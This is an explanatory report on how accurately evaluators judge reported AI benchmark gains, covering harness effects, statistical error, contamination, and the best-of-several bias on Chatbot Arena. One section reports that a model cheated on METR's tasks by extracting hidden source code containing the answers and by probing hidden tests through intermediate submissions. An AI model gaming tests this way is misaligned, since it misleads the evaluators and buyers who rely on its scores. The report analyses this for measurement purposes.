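# Judging reported gains in AI capability: how accurate evaluators are and how to correct their errors

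## What it means to judge a reported gain accurately

AI developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In the simplest case, a model's score is the percentage of tasks it gets right. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes its scores beside those of earlier models. The improvement the developer claims is the reported gain. Evaluators, who may be research institutes, forecasters, software buyers or public officials, have to judge from that figure how much progress there has been.

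OpenAI's release of 17 November 2026 is a typical case. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, the units of text that a model writes and customers pay for. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step assignments. The gain was 6.2 points on GDPval v2, OpenAI's own benchmark. Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, published its measurements the same day in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number, but no better on its Coding Agent Index.

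These figures do not contradict one another, because "how much better is it?" is several questions at once:

- Better than what, and under which settings? OpenAI also compared Astra with a rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It ran Astra at the "xhigh" reasoning setting against Fable at its maximum, and Astra's score covered 122 tasks where Fable's covered 113.
- Would another tester who ran the same benchmark find the same gap?
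- Could a gap of that size come about by chance?
- How did the model do on benchmarks that the announcement leaves out?
- Would the gap survive on tasks that neither model has met before?
- Which ability has improved?
- What can a user now do, or do more cheaply, that the old model put out of reach?

### From the score to real work

Judging a reported gain accurately requires distinguishing five quantities: the reported score, the score that someone other than the developer would measure, the score on new questions of the same kind, the underlying capability, and the effect on people's work. An evaluator who treats the reported score as a measure of the effect on people's work assumes, without checking, that each quantity reflects the next. Each of these four assumptions can make a gain look too large or too small.

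An independent run may give a different score from the developer's because it uses a different harness. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits its time. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day: 99.9% on one harness and 62.7% on a harness that treats all developers' models alike (Digital Matters, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) gives 7.8% for its predecessor, so the gain is 92 points with the first score and 55 with the second. Outside testers can also score a model too low. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research institute Epoch AI, explains that commercial services that host a model sometimes cut off its answers or return errors, which a tester may count as failures. One developer, MiniMax, reported a difference of 23 points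 on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

New questions matter because a model's training data may contain the old questions or their answers. This contamination raises the model's score without a matching rise in ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which the model scored 100%, but only 39% after the benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The 61-point drop doesn't measure how much the original benchmark overstated the gain, because the rebuilt tasks may be harder and the model's predecessor would probably have lost points on them too. If the predecessor had memorised more of the original questions than the new model, the original benchmark would even have understated the gain.

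Psychologists study the step from scores to capability under the name "construct validity". *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what one wants to measure. The paper reviews 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and finds weaknesses in almost all of them. Researchers disagree about what would count as proof of validity, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts two of the answers. On the first, validity depends on whether a score correlates with measurements of other abilities as a theory predicts. A claim that general ability has risen therefore gets weaker when a score that ought to rise with it stays flat, as the new Astra's coding index did. The second, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, requires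 evidence and assumptions that link a measurement to a particular interpretation and use, so the same benchmark can support one claim about a model and fail to support another.

A third approach is statistical. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats capabilities as hidden quantities and estimates them from a large collection of benchmark results. These estimates predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than model size alone did.

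Benchmark points are a poor unit of capability. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists Fable 5.2 at 13.6 points above Fable 5.1 on a coding benchmark and 37.3 points above it on a robotics benchmark. A high starting score also limits how many points a model can gain. In OpenAI's figures, as reported by The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a gain of 14.6 points out of a possible 17, and it cut the share of problems failed from 17.0% to 2.4%, or to about a seventh. Once the best models all score near the maximum, a state known as saturation, even a large improvement adds few points.

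A benchmark score leaves out much of what determines how useful a model is. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), recalls that Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, while OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 65%. Chan nevertheless judged the OpenAI model more useful, and it was substantially better at coding and mathematics. A small gain in score can also matter a lot if the model is cheap. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model in the November release, gained only 2 points on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis notes that this brought it level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A firm that could not afford to use the older Astra at scale would consider that a large gain.

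### Chance error and bias

Suppose that a model answers 80% of 198 questions correctly. With a different 198 questions of the same kind, it would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a proportion p measured on n questions,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the example, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 percentage points. Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He calculates the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is roughly 74% to 86%.

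A gain is the difference between two scores, each of which has random error. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 4.0 points when each score has a standard error of 2.8. The gain would then have to be nearly 8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Evaluators can detect smaller gains by giving both models the same questions and comparing the scores question by question, since models tend to miss the same questions. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold drops to about 5.6 points. When scores are around 80%, establishing a 5-point gain takes about 490 questions without this pairing and about 250 with it.

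Many published gains are of about this size. Agents' Last Exam has 122 tasks, so the standard error of a score can be as high as 4.5 points. Partial credit and pairing would lower it, but the headline figure of 5.2 points doesn't show by how much. When Epoch AI varied the prompts and sampling settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark with 198 questions, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even with a few thousand questions, a gap of 2 points is frequently within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons. Questions that come in groups also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. When Miller accounted for the grouping in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to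 1.34 points.

Repeating a test reduces only part of the chance error in a score. A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and averaging several answers reduces the error from that variation. The error that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain can be reduced only by adding questions. Miller gives a worked example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

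Bias is error in a consistent direction, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Chan gives the example of GPT-4o, for which OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU in May 2024. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, but compared it with models that had not been prompted this way. With the same prompting as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. This reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus, which scored 86.8%, from 1.9 points to 0.4. With 16,000 questions the standard error is under 0.3 points, so an evaluator who looked only at the error bar would have trusted the 1.9-point lead.

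The two kinds of error combine as √(bias² + SE²). With a bias of 4 points and a standard error of 3, the typical total error is 5 points. Averaging nine independent measurements with the same bias reduces the standard error to 1, but the total error only to 4.1. Even with a hundred measurements, the total is still 4.0. Bias that affects both models equally cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so a faulty answer key that lowers both scores by 3 points doesn't change the gain. Bias distorts the gain when it favours one model, as when the new model gets a better harness or the old model's score is outdated.

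Caution can also bias an evaluation. Chan describes a study in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five component tasks of biological weapons design. OpenAI corrected its statistics as if the five were unrelated tests, which made it harder for any one result to count as significant, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the components belong to a single task and that their combined effect was significant. The disagreement is over whether the study tested one hypothesis or five. If Chan is right, a correction meant to prevent false positives led OpenAI to underrate a real gain.

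### Four yardsticks of accuracy

No one can look up a model's true capability, so evaluators have four substitutes to check a judgement against. The same judgement can pass on one and fail on another.

The easiest check is to repeat the measurement. Agreement between two testers rules out a misreported score or a lucky run, but not a fault that both tests share, such as a contaminated question set. Epoch AI found no significant difference between developers' scores and its own for eight models on GPQA-Diamond, but it notes that this comparison would not reveal a systematic bias in its own method. A test with standard errors of 2 to 3 points also could not reliably detect that a developer had inflated its scores by one point.

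Fresh test questions can expose memorised answers and training aimed too narrowly at one benchmark. The evaluator has to test both the old and new models on them, because if only the new model is tested, a lower score than on the original benchmark may only mean that the fresh questions are harder. Scores on fresh questions also have their own chance error, which is often larger because there are fewer questions. And because these are still test questions, a model that does well on them may still be of little help to an engineer.

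An evaluator who judges that a gain is real can be tested by having them state a probability for something that should follow from it, then scoring the forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose an evaluator gives an 80% probability that an independent run will confirm at least half of a reported gain. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if that happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

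A single forecast reveals little about an evaluator's accuracy, because a sound judgement can turn out wrong by chance. Over ten forecasts, of which eight came true, an evaluator who said 80% each time would have an average Brier score of 0.16. One who said 95% each time would average 0.18, which is worse because lower scores are better, and the difference reflects overconfidence. Scoring forecasts this way takes time, and it is only as good as the event that settles the question. Correctly predicting a contaminated benchmark result, for example, doesn't show that the forecaster judged the model's capability accurately.

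Results in real-world use come closest to what most people mean by progress. Uplift studies measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* lists them among the measures with a natural unit, but says such measures are harder to obtain. Real-world results are also harder to attribute to the model, because staff, tools and working habits change along with it.

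Reported gains are hard to judge even with close access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR instead used benchmark scores to estimate the company's pace, and found it was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

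Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR also cautioned that its own estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025, the period used for comparison, may have been unusually slow. Further automation of research could instead make the estimate too low. METR therefore gives an overall range of 1.3 to 3 times, which is wider than the statistical interval. Anthropic's earlier figure, 1.7 times, was lower than METR's because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic redacted from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of that evidence had more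 than one plausible interpretation.

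## Checking what was run and repeating the measurement

An evaluator who wants to repeat a measurement first has to find out what the developer ran, and the announcement may not show that. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's page on GPT-6 Astra from its launch on 3 September 2026. Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath stayed at 97.6%. The score that OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and rose to 83% the next day, so Astra's lead went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. On an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI raised the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because the higher figure came from a reasoning setting that customers cannot buy. Some edits helped Anthropic, raising two of its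 models' scores on a health benchmark by 1.5 and 1.9 points. OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few points with the harness, the run and the checkpoint (the saved version of the model).

Before comparing two scores, an evaluator should check that these match:

- The model version, including its reasoning setting. Developers sometimes test a version that they never release.
- The harness, which many sources call a scaffold.
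- The number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run, but solved 46% at least once in 32 runs.
- The compute budget, meaning the limit on tokens, time or money.
- The question subset. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.
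- The scoring rule, including how the tester treats crashes and rule-breaking.

### How far harnesses and providers move a score

Even a multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. Epoch AI compared four common programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found that they word the instructions differently. Their default temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, ranges from 0 to 1.0. These differences usually matter little for current reasoning models on a test this simple.

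They matter more on agentic benchmarks, where a model works through a task in many steps using tools that the harness supplies. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks models on agentic benchmarks, and concluded that the harness can sometimes matter almost as much as the model. Epoch AI adds that weaker models are the most sensitive to the harness. A bare harness may therefore show a larger gain from an old model to a new one than users of a good coding tool would notice.

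An open model's score also depends on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran the same models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best of 15 hosts and below 40% with the worst. The errors and cut-off answers mentioned earlier caused part of the spread. In one case the reasoning setting never reached the host, so a model performed the same whether reasoning was set to low, medium or high.

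A careful tester would rarely be off by 40 points. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the answer wrong, but for its published scores it normally retries until the errors are gone. A more worrying finding is that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so an outside tester who measures an open model in its first days is likely to underrate the gain.

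### GPQA-Diamond: developers' scores against independent ones

Epoch AI tested whether this leeway puts developers' scores well above independent ones on GPQA-Diamond. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had run itself and compared the developer's published score with its own. Mistral had published no score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

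| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
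| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference was statistically significant. The two largest, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, were each one standard error, and chance alone produces a difference at least that big about a third of the time.

Eight separate tests could all miss a small inflation that the developers have in common, so it helps to pool them. The differences add up to 5.3 points, which makes the mean excess 5.3/8, or about 0.7 points. If the errors for different models are independent, the standard error of that mean is

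SE = √(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7² + 2.7²)/8 ≈ 1.0

The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 2.5 points. Without Mistral Large, whose score came from a third party, the mean excess is about 1.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0 and a 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.1.

These intervals exclude an average inflation of 4 or 5 points on this test, but they are compatible with no inflation or with 2 points. Six of the eight developers' scores were above Epoch AI's, but if each score were equally likely to be above or below, six or more would be above about 14% of the time. Epoch AI would need nearly 60 models measured this precisely to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an average inflation of one point. If a developer inflated only the new model's score, an inflation of 2 points would account for most of a reported gain of 3 points but little of a gain of 15.

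The standard error of 1.0 is approximate. It leaves out the chance error in the developers' own runs, and including that would widen the interval. But both sides used the same 198 questions, so luck in the choice of questions affects both scores alike and largely cancels, which would narrow the interval.

GPQA-Diamond is also a short exam with fixed answers, where a developer has few ways to help its model. Good agreement on it is weak evidence of good agreement on benchmarks where the harness and the budget can change a score by 10 points or more.

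### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of math problems that can take a specialist hours or days, and models may write and run code while they work. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The gain over earlier models was therefore at least 23 points by OpenAI's figure and about 8 by Epoch AI's.

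Chance cannot explain a gap of 15 points, because the standard error of the difference is under 4. But the two measurements differed in several ways:

- OpenAI had tested a prerelease model. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had since made o3 cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs its own reasoning benchmarks, also found that the released o3 performed significantly worse than the December version, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports.
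- OpenAI had used more computing power. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said at the December presentation that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", in a remark that BusinessGhana quotes. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering.
- The question sets were different. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI's result may refer to an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. It adds that OpenAI may have had a more powerful harness.

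The question set alone probably does not account for the gap. If all 180 problems are among the 290, a model that solved a quarter of the 180, or 45 problems, would score 15.5% on the larger set even if it failed every added problem. Differences in the model, the harness and the computing power would have to explain the rest, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed. Contamination was another possible explanation, because OpenAI had funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

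An evaluator who took the December figure as a description of the product would have overrated o3 by about 15 points. But anyone who dismissed it as marketing would have been surprised by how soon a released model passed it. GPT-5 did so within a year, scoring 29% in a single run on the 290 problems by October 2025, and scores have risen far higher since.

### One model, two harnesses

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. The two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, both come from the ARC Prize Foundation, so who ran the test doesn't explain the difference.

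The harnesses differ in how much they keep from earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness, as it stood in July, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had to work out the game again at each move from a record of past moves and its own brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. ARC Prize's Standard harness still limits the model to notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning between moves and condenses old material instead of deleting it (compaction).

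ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
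| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

Changing the reasoning effort moves Astra's score by 45 points on the Standard harness and by 3 points on the Provider Adapter. With no reasoning on the adapter, Astra scores 34 points higher than it does at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The headline figure of 99.9% is the best of six settings, and picking the best result biases the figure upward. The budget also needs checking, because ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000 and all twelve Astra results cost more. Under the same policy, ARC Prize reports a single run without averaging.

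Much of the press reported that Astra gained 92 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure compares scores from different harnesses. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, OpenAI measured 38.3% for Sol, which would make Astra's gain about 62 points.

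The 62-point gain is approximate because OpenAI used the public games, while ARC Prize tests on a semi-private set. ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private games, but on the official harness Sol scored lower on them, with 7.8% on the leaderboard against 13.3% on the public games. Still, the gain is 55 to 62 points in two comparisons where the harnesses roughly match, far below the 92 points found by comparing scores from different harnesses.

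The right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to know. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers' models under identical conditions, and the adapter to show what a model can do with its developer's own tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different developers creates a "potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

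### When the model breaks the rules

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn what was in the hidden tests.

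METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR counts the same runs as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. It also changes Sol's ranking. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

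Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer who needs the work done properly, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success overestimates ability when the model could not have solved the task honestly. METR believes that the wording of the task and of the harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which further complicates the estimate.

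METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

### Scores that are too low

OpenAI's experiment on ARC-AGI-3 shows that Sol's score of 7.8% badly understated its ability. Retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI already used in its own products, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later measurements of Astra show a large effect of the same kind.

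The Decoder reported that Sol's corrected score of 38.3% beat the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. This comparison was unfair because Opus 5's score came from the official test, which used a different harness and question set.

Too small a token budget has a similar effect, though the effect was modest in the one case that Epoch AI describes in detail. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with a limit ten times as high. It had reached the lower limit on only 3% of the problems, so the limit can explain at most 3 of the 4 points, and the rest is probably variation between runs. Epoch AI raised the limit for all its FrontierMath tests in November 2025 but reran only some recent, high-performing models. Comparing a new model with an older one that it did not rerun may therefore overstate the gain.

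Technical failures also lower scores. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, it marked 21 of the 290 problems wrong because errors in the connection to the model made them fail repeatedly. The model scored 10%. If it had solved the failed problems at the same rate as the others, it would have scored about 11%. For Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 38% with 10 failed problems, the same correction adds a little over 1 point. Readers can make this correction only because Epoch AI published the number of failures.

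A generic harness can perform as well as a developer's own. In February, METR (2026) compared its standard harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Neither tool gave a longer time horizon, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an independent score is too low merely because the tester didn't use the developer's software, but can check by running the same model both ways.

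### Do benchmarks miss most of what models can do?

In *The Capability Frontier: Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks usually understate what models can do. They gave the questions from 16 benchmarks to 21 models, ten times each, and compared the best single model on each benchmark with what all 21 could achieve together.

On average, the best single model answered 82.4% of questions correctly. An oracle that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right would reach 88.8%. If every model answered once and a perfect judge picked a correct answer whenever there was one, the score would be 91.7%, rising to 95.2% with ten answers from each model.

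The 82% in the subtitle is a reduction in errors. The difference in accuracy is 12.8 points, and the single model's score is about 87% of the oracle's. The averaging method also enlarges the reduction. Fowler and colleagues calculate it for each benchmark and then take the mean, so an improvement from 97.4% to 100% on an easy coding test counts as a 100% reduction. The reduction is 73% when calculated from the average scores. The abstract describes the comparison as matched in cost, but in the paper's table the ten-answer version costs about 55 times as much as the best single model.

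Much of the reported gain comes from assuming a perfect judge, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one. GPQA-Diamond offers four possible answers to each question, so if 21 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time. The reported 100% on this benchmark, with one answer from each of 21 models, is therefore hardly evidence of knowledge. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats the judge as free and infallible, and that real judges would reduce the gains. They also correct for the upward bias from picking the best of several noisy results.

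FrontierMath is a better test of how much a single run misses, because its answers are too complicated to guess. Epoch AI found that at least one run by some model had solved 57% of the problems, while the best single run solved 29%. It estimated that the total would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs. Models from different developers also tended to solve the same problems, which limits the gain from switching between them. Of the 165 solved problems, 140 were solved in at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch AI compared.

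A user benefits from the extra answers only if there is a way to tell which one is right. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run 32 attempts and keep one that passes. Someone who asks a medical question and gets 32 different answers has no such check, so the single-run score is the better guide for them.

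## Correcting for publication of the best of several attempts

Developers also choose among attempts. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a developer usually finishes training with several candidate versions of a model that do well on different tasks. If it tests them all and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high, even if each test was fair, because the top-scoring version was probably lucky as well as able. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

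### How large the winner's curse is

Suppose that a developer tests N variants of equal ability, and that each score has a standard error of s. The highest score then belongs to the variant with the largest chance error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest score is too high on average by

overstatement = m(N) × s

Here m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

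| N | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(N) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The first few attempts do most of the damage. Going from 10 variants to 100 adds less than one standard error.

Singh and colleagues prove that the overstatement is positive for any distribution of chance errors. If F(x) is the probability that one score is at most x, the probability that all N scores are at most x is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the highest of several scores tends to exceed a single score.

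When all variants answer the same questions, an easy set of questions raises every score and has little effect on which variant wins. The error that affects the choice is s√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the variants' chance errors. For a score of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, s is 2.8 points. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the relevant error to 2.0 points, and the best of ten equally good variants then scores about 3 points too high.

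Variants usually differ in ability as well. If their true abilities have a standard deviation of t, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the highest score exceeds the average by m(N) times that amount. On average, a fraction s²/(s² + t²) of the winner's lead over the average is chance and the rest is real, which gives

overstatement = m(N) × s²/√(s² + t²)

real improvement = m(N) × t²/√(s² + t²)

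If the scores of ten variants have a noise standard deviation of s = 6.3 Chatbot Arena rating points, and the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of t = 20, the winner scores about 32 points above the average variant. About 3 of those points are noise and 29 are real. If the variants had been equally good, the winner would have led the average by only 10 points, all of them noise. Larger true differences make the error smaller because the truly best variant is more likely to win. The 29 points count as progress only if the developer releases the winning variant.

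The error in a reported gain also depends on how the developer chose the older model. If each score is the best of 27 equally good variants with the same standard error, the two overstatements cancel. If the older score was the best of 50 and the new one comes from a single test, the gain looks too small. With s = 6.3, a true gain of 20 points would appear as about 6.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

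On Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls it one of the most influential leaderboards for language models and says that billions of dollars of investment now depend on assessments based on its scores. LMArena, which runs the site, converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that a user prefers model i to model j is

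P = 1/(1 + e^(βj − βi))

where β is a model's strength. LMArena then rescales β to points similar to chess ratings. A lead of 32 points means that users prefer the leader about 55% of the time.

Singh and colleagues gathered data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The published records leave out private tests of unreleased models. To find these tests, they collected another 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had developed it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on the separate vision leaderboard.

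These counts are probably too low, because the researchers did not check every specialised leaderboard. They may also contain errors, because a model can name the wrong maker. Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had asked LMArena why its model seemed to appear less often than others.

Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew they could run private tests. LMArena disputes this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, citing a policy published in March 2024 and saying that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. LMArena also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Whichever account is right, a comparison between two developers is biased when one tested many more variants than the other.

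### Is the effect 100 points or 11?

To estimate the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. Testing 20 variants raised the highest rating by about 50 points. In a summary in the same paper, they give the increase as about 100 points for just 10 variants. These figures are inconsistent, because if 20 variants add 50 points, the formula gives about 41 for 10.

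LMArena objected that an earlier version of the simulation, which had shown a gain of 100 points, drew ratings from a normal distribution with an arbitrarily chosen variance, so the result reflected that choice and nothing about the Arena. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with chance error, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena ran its own simulation of identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and found an overstatement of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues now describe a simulation that generates votes and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them.

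LMArena's figure can be checked with the formula for equal variants. When two models are evenly matched, n votes measure the difference in β with a standard error of 2/√n. One unit of β is 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points, which gives

s ≈ 347/√n

With 3,000 votes, s is 6.3 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high (2.25 × 6.3). This is close to LMArena's 11, and ties could explain the difference. Counting a tie as half a win reduces the chance error, and if about 40% of votes were ties, the formula would also give 11. For Meta's 27 variants, the same calculation without ties gives up to 13 points.

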